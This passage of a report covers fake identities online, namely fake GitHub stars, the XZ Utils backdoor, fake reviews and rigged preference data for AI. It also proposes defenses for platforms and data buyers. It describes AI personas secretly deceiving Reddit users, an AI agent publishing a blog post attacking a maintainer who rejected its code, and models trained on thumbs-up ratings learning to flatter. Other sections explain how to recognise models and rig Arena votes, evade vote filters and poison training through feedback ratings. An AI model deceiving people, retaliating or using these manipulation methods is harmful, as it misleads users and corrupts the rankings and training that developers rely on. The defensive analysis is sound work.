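The search found 6 million suspected fake stars. Fake accounts also star popular projects to look normal, so a project can receive fake stars without having bought any. The researchers therefore looked for projects that had received more than 50 suspected stars in a single month, if those were most of the stars received that month and suspected stars made up more than 10 percent of the project's stars overall. This left 18,617 projects.

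About 90 percent of those projects had disappeared from GitHub when the researchers checked, compared with 5 percent of a random sample. This supports the method, though GitHub may have removed some of the projects for other reasons, such as copyright violations. The researchers warn that even if they were right 99 percent of the time, they would have wrongly accused about 180 projects. They don't think public data is enough to justify punishing anyone, and suggest that GitHub check its private records, such as IP addresses.

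Buying stars seems to be a poor way to build a lasting audience. A 1 percent increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07 percent more real stars the next month, but slightly fewer later. The next month's gain was about a fifth of that associated with the same increase in real stars. This doesn't prove that the purchases caused the later decline, because inexperienced developers might both buy stars and attract few users.

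A criminal may not need a lasting audience, and the later loss of real stars would not deter one who planned to leave within a week. Most of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and the researchers infer that they were probably malware. About 84 percent of the projects with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

### The maintainer who did not exist

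XZ Utils is a free compression tool used by nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). In March 2024 a developer found that recent releases contained a back door, hidden code that could let an attacker run commands on some computers without logging in. The code came from "Jia Tan", a trusted maintainer whose real identity remains unknown and who may have been several people.

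*Closing the Chain* (2025) describes two other accounts, suspected of being false identities, that spent months pressing XZ's lead maintainer, Lasse Collin, to promote Jia Tan. Collin answered that the project was an unpaid hobby and that Jia Tan would have a bigger role, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024). The table compares the XZ case with how a fake borrower is cultivated, using both papers and the timeline in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025).

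| Stage | Fake borrower | "Jia Tan" |
|---|---|---|
| Building a record | Pays bills on time | Sends small, useful code changes from late 2021 |
| Outside support | Strangers sell a place on their card accounts | Suspected false accounts demand a promotion in 2022 |
| Growing trust | Lenders raise the credit limit | Approves code by December 2022, publishes a release in March 2023 and controls the website by January 2024 |
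| Abuse | Borrows to the limit and disappears | Adds the back door in February and March 2024 |

The attack did not require AI. Jia Tan's first contributions came about a year before the release of ChatGPT, and the pressure campaign used only a few names. AI can write both useful code and impatient emails, so it could now help one attacker run the same kind of attack on many projects at once.

Jia Tan's record was also harder to dismiss than a borrowed credit history, because much of the work was real. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) concludes that such an attacker is still hard to distinguish from an enthusiastic volunteer. It cites another developer with a fairly new account, who supplied a feature and contributed nothing after the backdoor was discovered. That person may have helped the attackers or may have just stopped volunteering.

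A personhood credential would have shown that a real person controlled the account, but not what that person intended. Requiring several people to approve each release might have helped more. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) notes that XZ had no such requirement and proposes approval by two out of three people, but does not test this on a reconstruction of the attack. The approvers must also be independent, because the release would still have passed if the attacker had controlled two of the three. A project with only one volunteer may not have three people to ask.

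### AI personas on Change My View

Change My View is a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments in these discussions.

The draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three versions of the system. One received only the post. Another also received a second model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the poster's history. The third had been trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked the best, and a researcher reviewed it for harmful content. The account then waited at least ten minutes before posting, so that it would not seem unusually fast.

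The comments earned deltas in 17, 18 and 9 percent of the analyzed cases respectively, compared with about 3 percent for human comments. But the draft excluded posts that users later deleted, which left 478 of 1,061. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about 8 percent. A delta records what someone wrote in a discussion and may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

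Some comments relied on invented personas, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' announcement, preserved in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). Readers who gave these comments extra weight because of the writer's supposed experience were relying on fabricated evidence.

The accounts collected more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, so a minimum karma score would have done little to keep such accounts out once they were established. The researchers said no user had voiced suspicion that AI wrote the comments. Reddit had removed some of the accounts before the researchers came forward, but this had not exposed the operation behind them. Another 13 were still active, and Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment, according to 404 Media's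 *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The researchers argued that the subject's importance justified breaking the forum's rules. The moderators said they would have refused permission, and critics objected to deceiving people without their consent. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

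By 2026, AI agents were also acting under their own names. In February an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a free charting library. After a volunteer maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him. A single agent using one name is not a Sybil attack, and it isn't a fake person if it is open about being AI. But someone running several agents could have one submit code while the others complained that the maintainer was slow to respond.

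### What the review laws can reach

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued fake reviews under older law, including in a 2019 case against a seller of weight-loss supplements. A rule that took effect in October 2024 allows it to seek fines from businesses that knowingly buy or sell fake reviews, including reviews attributed to people who do not exist. The rule also covers trade in fake followers and other false signs of social media influence. In December 2025 the FTC sent warning letters to ten companies.

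According to Meng and colleagues, the UK government estimated in 2023 that at least one in ten product reviews on e-commerce platforms was probably fake. A UK consumer law that took effect in April 2025 bans fake reviews and requires businesses that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against them. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

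The duty on publishers matters because many sellers are hard for a national regulator to reach. Sherry He and colleagues found trademark records for about 70 percent of the products in their study, and 84 percent of those products had sellers in China. Amazon is much easier to fine, and it can delete the reviews. Enforcement can still be slow. In May 2020 the British regulator announced an investigation into misleading reviews, and Amazon formally promised stronger measures in June 2025.

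Warning letters and promises aren't evidence that people are buying fewer reviews. Researchers could check by repeating the 2020 count of Facebook groups used to buy reviews, which found about 23 active groups a day with an average of 16,000 members each. They would also need to check other apps, because sellers may have moved. Facebook deleted such groups in 2020, but new ones quickly replaced them.

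### What removal counts measure

Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). In July 2026, Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* reported that Reddit's updated AI systems were preventing about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day.

These figures show that Reddit is doing a lot of work, but they could rise either because detection has improved or because more spam is arriving. One spammer who opens a new account after every ban can also add hundreds to the total. Views of spam are a more useful measure than removals, since a fake recommendation that thousands of people read does more harm than one deleted before anybody sees it.

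The incentive to post fakes may also be growing. AI chatbots often cite Reddit, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026), so a planted recommendation might reach people who never visit the site.

The Amazon study found that Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on products whose sellers were buying them. But the average deletion took over 100 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. By the time Amazon deleted the reviews, the sellers had usually made the extra sales. A platform should therefore report how long fake reviews stayed visible and how many people saw them. It should also estimate how many it missed by planting some of its own and checking how many it catches.

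### Checking that suspicious accounts are human

In March 2026 Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to verify that a human was behind them. Most users would never see the request. Signs of automation, such as unusually fast posting, would trigger it, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Accounts that failed the check could face restrictions. Permitted bots would carry an "[App]" label.

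Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reported that Reddit's first verification methods included Face ID and passkeys, which let people approve a login with their own device, and that Reddit was also considering World ID. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reported that chief executive Steve Huffman said the company preferred outside services that would not reveal a user's legal identity to Reddit or their Reddit activity to the service.

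Selective checks are a sensible compromise for a site where people discuss illnesses and employers under nicknames. They should catch bots that have no person available to respond. But a passkey shows only that someone approved the request. One person can approve requests for twenty accounts, so a passkey does not show that the accounts belong to different people.

The Zurich personas would probably have passed a fingerprint check, because a researcher already reviewed every comment and could have touched the sensor as well. The posting delay might also have kept them from triggering a check at all. Paid Amazon reviewers and Jia Tan would have passed easily too.

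### A procedure for a platform

1. **Tie reputation to costly events.** Count completed purchases and accepted work, not likes or account age, and work out what it costs to fake them after refunds. If a seller gets most of the purchase price back, the price alone overstates the protection.

2. **Delay the effect.** Publish a new review if it may be useful, but wait before letting it change a product's average or search position. Half of the deletions in the Amazon study happened within 53 days, so a delay of that length would have kept about half of the deleted reviews from ever affecting the score. Honest new sellers would have to wait too, so a site could use a shorter delay for products with ordinary patterns of sales.

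3. **Block transfer and sale.** Keep reviews with the exact product that customers bought, and start a new rating if the seller replaces it with something else. When an account appears to change hands, suspend its special powers until the new holder earns them. Apply the same rule when a software project changes who controls its website, security contact or releases.

4. **Examine groups before single accounts.** Look for accounts that repeatedly review the same unrelated products or star the same projects within a few weeks. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024) takes this approach to Amazon products. When staff confirm one fake, they should search for the rest of the group before banning it, because a ban tells the attacker to change methods. They should also let the group's members explain themselves before imposing a penalty.

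5. **Audit trusted accounts before they gain new powers.** Review an account before it can approve other people's work, moderate a forum or publish software. Read a sample of its past contributions, including those on other projects, and check whether the people who recommend it have done anything else. Require a second, independent person to approve the most dangerous actions, even for someone with years of good work. If a project has only one exhausted volunteer, the companies that depend on it should pay for a second reviewer.

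6. **Measure what got through.** Plant test accounts, investigate a random sample of trusted ones, and record how much influence each confirmed fake had before removal. Tell members when a group has deceived them, and correct any scores it changed.

The procedure is failing if planted accounts gain special powers, if products lose their high ratings soon after a burst of reviews, or if merchants can still deliver reputation at the same price. A rising price for a working account would be better evidence of progress than a rising number of bans. The platform should also track how many honest newcomers give up, since it could reduce fakes by making it too hard for anyone to join.

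## Protecting human-preference data used to train and rank AI models

People who judge AI models usually see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices, called human-preference data, to rank finished models and to train new ones. Someone who pretends to be many different judges can therefore push a model up a public ranking or influence how a chatbot answers everyone who uses it.

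### From choices to scores

Most rankings turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It gives each competitor a score θ and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on their two scores:

P(A beats B) = e^θ(A) / (e^θ(A) + e^θ(B))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of winning a comparison. Software searches for the scores that best fit all the votes together, so it can rank two models that nobody has compared directly.

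Suppose 100 people compare model A with model C, and another 100 compare model B with C. If C's score is zero, the scores of A and B are each the natural logarithm of that model's ratio of wins to losses.

| Votes | A against C | B against C | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest votes only | 60–40 | 58–42 | 0.405 | 0.323 |
| With six fake votes for B over C | 60–40 | 64–42 | 0.405 | 0.421 |
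| With four fake votes for C over A | 60–44 | 58–42 | 0.310 | 0.323 |

A leads on the honest votes, and B leads in the other two rows. In the last row, the attacker put B on top without voting in any contest that involved B.

Training often uses the same formula. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) describes how annotators compare pairs of answers and an algorithm learns a reward function, which scores each answer. This function is usually a neural network called a reward model, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that get high scores. The reward model also scores answers that nobody has judged, so fake judgments about a few answers can affect the scores of many others.

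### Rigging a public leaderboard

The best-known public ranking is Arena, which opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. Anyone can type a question, read answers from two randomly chosen models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, which is supposed to stop people from voting for a favorite.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that this anonymity is easy to break. Models have distinctive wording, so simple software that counted words could recognize most of the models tested with over 95 percent accuracy. The researchers then simulated an attacker who keeps sending questions and votes for a chosen model whenever it appears. They added these votes to a copy of Arena's past data, so the real ranking was not affected.

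| Change in rank | Votes needed | Questions the attacker has to send |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker has to send about 60 questions for each useful vote because the chosen model rarely appears. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to also use the other battles. As in the last row of the earlier example, a vote between two other models can help the attacker's favorite by hurting its rival.

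In an idealized simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about ten places. Voting only in that model's own battles raised it about four places, and even voting only in battles between other models raised it five or six. In a harder test with 25 models, where software had to guess the names, the average gain was three to five places.

New models' ratings are the easiest to manipulate because they are based on few votes. Suppose a model has won half of its 1,000 battles. Fifty fake wins would raise its rating by about 17 points on the chess-style scale that Arena uses, if its opponents' ratings stayed the same. For a model with 50,000 votes, the same fifty wins would add about a third of a point. Arena's policy of April 30, 2026 requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. The policy also allows the site to show new models more often,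 which helps their ratings settle but also lets an attacker encounter them sooner.

### What the attack costs and which defenses work

Huang and colleagues break the attacker's bill into three parts:

⌈N/m⌉ × cost of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of the recognition software

Here N is the number of actions, such as questions sent, and m is the number each account can perform before the site stops it. With no limits and no charge per action, the attacker needs one account and pays about $440, nearly all of it for the software.

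If the site requires a phone number and allows 50 questions per account, taking a model from fifth to first would require 4,120 accounts. At the average US price of $0.26 for a phone code, those accounts would cost about $1,070 if every code worked. But if the limit is 50 questions per day, an attacker who can wait a month needs only 138 accounts, which cost about $36. An operator therefore has to limit an account's total influence on a ranking as well as how many questions it can ask per day.

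Ignoring repeated questions would be a far stronger defense if the attacker had to retrain the software for every new question. At an estimated $2.20 per question, the same attack would then cost over $450,000. But Min and colleagues' software also worked on questions it had not been trained on. In a test on 30 such answers from each of three models, collected from Arena, it identified the right model for at least 22 of each model's 30 answers. A developer promoting its own model can identify that model's answers more reliably by hiding a watermark in them.

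Both teams also tried to detect rigged votes statistically. Honest voters tend to prefer the models that other people prefer, so a test can flag someone whose votes are very unlikely under the public ranking. The test caught attackers who voted at random when their favorite model was absent, but not those who copied the public ranking in those battles. One attack that Min and colleagues tested could evade detection by making about a fifth of its votes look normal, while losing less than 15 percent of its gain.

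Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly false ratings so that attackers who copy them can be detected. This improved detection, but larger errors also changed the order of the models, making the ranking less useful to honest readers. They accept that no defense can stop a rich attacker who hires many people to vote.

### Arena's protections in 2026

When Huang and colleagues contacted Chatbot Arena in August 2024, it already had bot detection and limits on voting, and it was adding logins and more CAPTCHA checks. Its operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is only mildly reassuring, because an attacker who copied ordinary votes would probably have gone unnoticed.

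The site has since added other protections, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In September 2025 it began removing votes from people with statistically unusual patterns. In January 2026 it applied its filters more consistently, including one for answers that reveal a model's name. In March it restricted votes on videos to the person who wrote the prompt. Other members of its Discord community could previously vote too.

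In May 2026 Arena corrected for two biases in a new source of votes. People favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using. Arena could correct these biases because it knew which answer was on the left and which company had made each model, but it has no label showing which votes come from fake people.

Arena's *FAQ* still invites people to vote as often as they like, though votes count only if cast while the models are anonymous. A small group of enthusiasts can therefore have a large influence without faking anything. Outsiders cannot easily measure this influence. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, which analyzed Arena votes in May 2026, notes that its data did not identify voters and that one person may have cast several votes.

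LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, now out of date, named Sybil attacks as a concern and promised to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. The April 2026 policy promises to share only a fraction of the site's data. Arena could give each voter a random code in every release, which would let researchers check for duplicate voters without exposing anyone.

Small differences at the top of a ranking based on human votes deserve little trust even without an attack, because bored voters can distort the ranking just as malicious ones can. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that removing just two votes, or 0.003 percent of the total, changed which model came first. It also cites a study in which replacing 10 percent of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

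Companies can also raise their models' rankings without fake voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4, and that a few companies could choose which scores to reveal. If 27 equally good variants each had a typical random error of 10 points, the luckiest would appear about 20 points better than it was. Arena now marks a score from private testing as preliminary until people have cast enough new votes after the model's release. This reduces the benefit of a lucky score, but companies may still test several variants.

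*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) argues that even a leaderboard run in good faith is vulnerable if it relies on Bradley–Terry. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking of AI agents that also uses signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes. Attackers can fake downloads too, but they have to imitate more of an ordinary user's behavior.

### Paid annotators

Developers also pay people to compare answers. These annotators have a different reason to cheat, since they usually earn money for each judgment and don't care which answer wins. An annotator can use several accounts to get around a limit on tasks per person, or rent someone else's account to pose as a resident of another country or a qualified nurse.

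An early warning came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. In 2018 researchers noticed that many survey responses came from the same map coordinates, and suspected bots. Aaron Moss and Leib Litman of TurkPrime, a company that helps researchers recruit participants online, found that many came from people abroad hiding their location behind American servers. When asked to name an eggplant in a picture, many chose "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English.

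Real workers can use AI to do their tasks for them. In 2023 Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts, and estimated from keystrokes and the text that 33 to 46 percent had used a language model. In a later study they estimated the share at about 30 percent. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to copy and paste cut this by about half.

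More recent results vary with the source of workers. For example, the detector that Prolific tested flagged far more responses from Mechanical Turk than from other suppliers. All these studies measured written work or survey answers, so they may be weak evidence about preference judgments. A worker who asks an AI which answer is better and then clicks that answer leaves no text to examine.

A worker who uses AI to judge responses is a real person, but a buyer of human-preference data is paying for the worker's own judgment. If the judgment comes from an AI, the buyer may unknowingly train a new model on an older model's preferences.

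Buyers often ask three annotators to judge each pair and take the majority view. This protects well against one worker with a few accounts. If that worker controls 5 percent of the accounts and the buyer assigns them at random, the worker will cast at least two of the three votes in only 0.7 percent of cases. But if 30 percent of workers separately consult the same AI, their votes are no more independent than those of one person with many accounts, and the AI will decide the result in about 22 percent of cases.

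### Feedback buttons

Many chatbots let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can use the ratings in training. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that an attacker can use these ratings to change how a model answers other people. Users can rate only the answers the chatbot gives them, but they also write the questions, which gives them some control over those answers. The attacker uses ratings to reward unusual answers produced in an artificial setting. After training, the model gave similar answers to ordinary questions.

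A few hundred examples had a measurable effect, even when mixed with honest feedback. One person could supply that many in a few days if the developer accepted unlimited ratings. If each account could contribute only five ratings per training round, 500 ratings would require 100 accounts.

Subjects that draw few ratings are probably the most exposed to fake ones. Suppose a chatbot receives millions of ratings a month, but only 40 about a small town's water supply. An attacker who adds 400 would supply 91 percent of that month's ratings on the subject, yet the increase would be hard to notice in the total. A developer should therefore look for bursts of ratings within each subject as well as across the whole service.

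Thumbs-up ratings would be a poor guide for training even if all fake users were removed. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot team that compared these ratings with its usual preference data. Users often pressed the button when they got a final answer but skipped it when the chatbot asked a useful question. They also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying good night. A model trained on these ratings could learn to flatter people and avoid asking questions.

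*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users rated conversations with Claude favorably even when those conversations risked undermining their judgment. The ratings covered whole conversations, and the researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a safer answer. Still, a developer who trained directly on such ratings might increase the risk to users' judgment.

*CharacterFlywheel* used user ratings only as an extra score when choosing among several answers the model had generated, and did not train on them directly. This also limits an attacker's influence, because fake ratings are weighed alongside other evidence about which answer is better.

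### Asking the public for rules

Some developers ask the public for general rules on how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. A survey company recruited people to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, and the organizers screened them for some familiarity with AI. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on rules drawn from the results.

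The organizers chose whom to invite, so nobody could join just by opening an account. However, the organizers depended on the survey company to make sure that each member was a distinct person who took part personally.

A counting rule that protects minorities from being outvoted can also give a well-organized set of fake participants a veto. The exercise used Polis, software that groups people who vote alike and looks for statements that every group supports. It multiplies the groups' levels of agreement, so a large group cannot simply outvote a small one. If 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another agree with a statement, it scores about 0.72. If fake participants vote alike often enough for the software to treat them as a third group, and only 5 percent of them agree, the score falls to 0.036.

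In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of setting rules for AI. It later reported difficulty recruiting people across the digital divide. In 2025, it asked about 1,000 people from several countries to rank possible answers to contested questions, then compared their choices with its own written rules. Staff decided which rules to change, so even if fake participants had skewed the rankings, they would still have had to persuade staff. But this also limited the public's influence to what the company allowed.

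### Why this is harder than finding fake borrowers

Fake annotators, like fake participants in a consultation, owe no payments, so a missed payment can't expose them. A question such as which of two poems is better also has no correct answer to check theirs against. People's preferences can be hard to recover even if everyone is honest and the developer has unlimited data. Procaccia and colleagues proved that with only two people and two answers, no method can always recover the average strength of their preferences.

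Suppose two people compare answers X and Y equally often, and X wins 60 percent of the comparisons. Both people may prefer X slightly, by 0.4 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. Or one may prefer X by 9.2 points while the other prefers Y by 1.4, which also gives 60 percent overall. Their average preference for X is then 3.9 points rather than 0.4. The combined total hides this disagreement, but a developer who knew who had cast each vote, and had enough votes from each person, could tell the two cases apart.

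The usual way to clean preference data can make rankings less accurate. Min and colleagues tested a filter that deletes a vote if the losing model had been a strong favorite. With the filter's threshold at 70 percent, their attack still raised a model by six or seven places. The filter can also delete honest votes. If voters honestly prefer model A to model B 75 percent of the time, it deletes every vote for B, so A appears to win every time.

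Votes that disagree with the majority may come from the people a developer most needs to hear. For example, Deaf users might consistently prefer a different description of a video, or members of a small religion might object to an answer that most people like. A filter that removes people for disagreeing would remove them too. Developers should look for signs that several accounts belong to one person, such as shared payment details, and should not treat an unusual opinion as evidence of fraud.

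### What technical defenses can do

Procaccia and colleagues designed a training method that limits the distortion from near-duplicate answers. If every possible answer is a point on a square map, with similar answers close together, the method weights each answer in the data by the share of the map that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their example, three answers at the corners have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If someone adds a near-copy of the third, the copy gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, slightly more than the original's 0.375.

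The experiment used descriptions of Paris, with an AI model standing in for human annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard method's top-scoring topic from romance to art but hardly changed the new method's scores. This was a single artificial example. The theory also assumes that each pair of answers is compared many times, whereas in practice often only one annotator judges a pair.

This defense works against copied answers but not copied people. A developer could try to extend it to annotators by giving less weight to those who judge alike. But this would penalize real communities with shared values, and an attacker could make fake accounts look different by varying their judgments on pairs that don't matter to the attack.

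A simpler defense is to limit each person's influence. Suppose 500 annotators supply 50,000 judgments, 5,000 of them from one person. A cap of 200 judgments per person would cut that person's share from 10 percent to about 0.4 percent. But the person could submit all 5,000 through 25 accounts, so strongly linked accounts should share one cap until the operator has checked them.

Repeated questions help find people who click at random. The buyer shows the same pair twice, days apart and with the answers in the opposite order. Someone clicking at random has a 5.5 percent chance of matching their earlier choices on at least eight of ten repeated pairs. The buyer should use pairs with a clear difference, because an honest person may change their mind about two good answers.

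Some items have a known right answer, such as a pair of replies in which one gets a sum wrong. These items catch careless workers, but an AI model will usually pass them, as will an attacker who answers honestly except when a particular company or topic comes up.

The most useful protection is a record of who made each judgment. If an investigator finds a fake annotator, the developer can remove all of that annotator's judgments, search for linked accounts and retrain the reward model. Without the record, the developer has to keep the bad data or throw away the whole dataset. The record needs to identify each annotator only by a random code, as long as someone can link the code to a payment account when there is good reason.

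### A procedure for a data buyer

1. **Decide whose preferences you need.** Write down the countries, languages and kinds of experience that matter before recruiting anyone. Set aside enough places for small groups to be able to study their views separately.
2. **Check people before they start and while they work.** Match each account to a distinct person and a distinct payment account. Repeat the check without warning, preferably on a short video call in which the person explains a recent judgment.
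3. **Pay for thought.** Set a rate that lets someone read both answers properly, and say plainly whether AI help is allowed. Ask for a short reason on a sample of items, so that reviewers have more than a click to examine.
4. **Record each judgment.** Store the annotator's code, the two answers, their order, the time taken and the version of the instructions. Keep identity documents separately and set a date for deleting them.
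5. **Assign work at random.** Don't let annotators choose which models or subjects to judge. Send some pairs to people from different suppliers, because workers at one supplier may share accounts or advice.
6. **Plant fakes and repeats.** Ask a few trusted people to run AI annotators and duplicate accounts through the normal process, and tell at least one of them how the checks work. Remove their judgments before training.
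7. **Investigate before deleting.** If several accounts agree unusually often, look for shared devices, addresses and payments. Then talk to the people. Compare how many each check removes from every group you set out to include.
8. **Test how much any one group matters.** Refit the ranking or retrain a small reward model without the busiest annotators, then without each linked group. If the leading model or the chatbot's behavior changes, collect more judgments from new people before relying on the result.

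Ratings from feedback buttons need extra safeguards. A developer should hold them for review before training, cap each account's contribution, and compare the model's answers on rare subjects before and after training. A sudden change on one subject is a reason to inspect the ratings behind it.

### Evidence to demand from a supplier

Most buyers of preference data never meet the annotators. Like the broadband companies that paid for comments on net neutrality, they can end up paying a contractor for responses attributed to people who never took part. The contract should therefore require evidence of participation that the buyer can check.

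| Supplier's claim | Evidence to ask for | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every annotator is a distinct person | Counts of accounts that share a device, payment account or identity document, and results of surprise video checks | The owner passes the check and hands the work to someone else |
| Annotators make their own judgments | Results from planted AI annotators, including some built by people who knew the checks | A worker consults an AI on a second device |
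| Annotators are qualified | License numbers checked with the issuer, and live interviews with a random sample | A qualified person rents out an account |
| Quality control removes bad work | Rejection rates by reason, country and language | The filter removes honest minorities |
| The supplier controls its workforce | Names of all subcontractors, their pay rates and a right to inspect them | A subcontractor passes work on without telling anyone |

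The buyer should also choose 20 annotators at random from each large batch and ask to speak to them. A few may be ill or have left, but if the supplier can't produce most of them, the buyer should not use the batch until the supplier explains who did the work.
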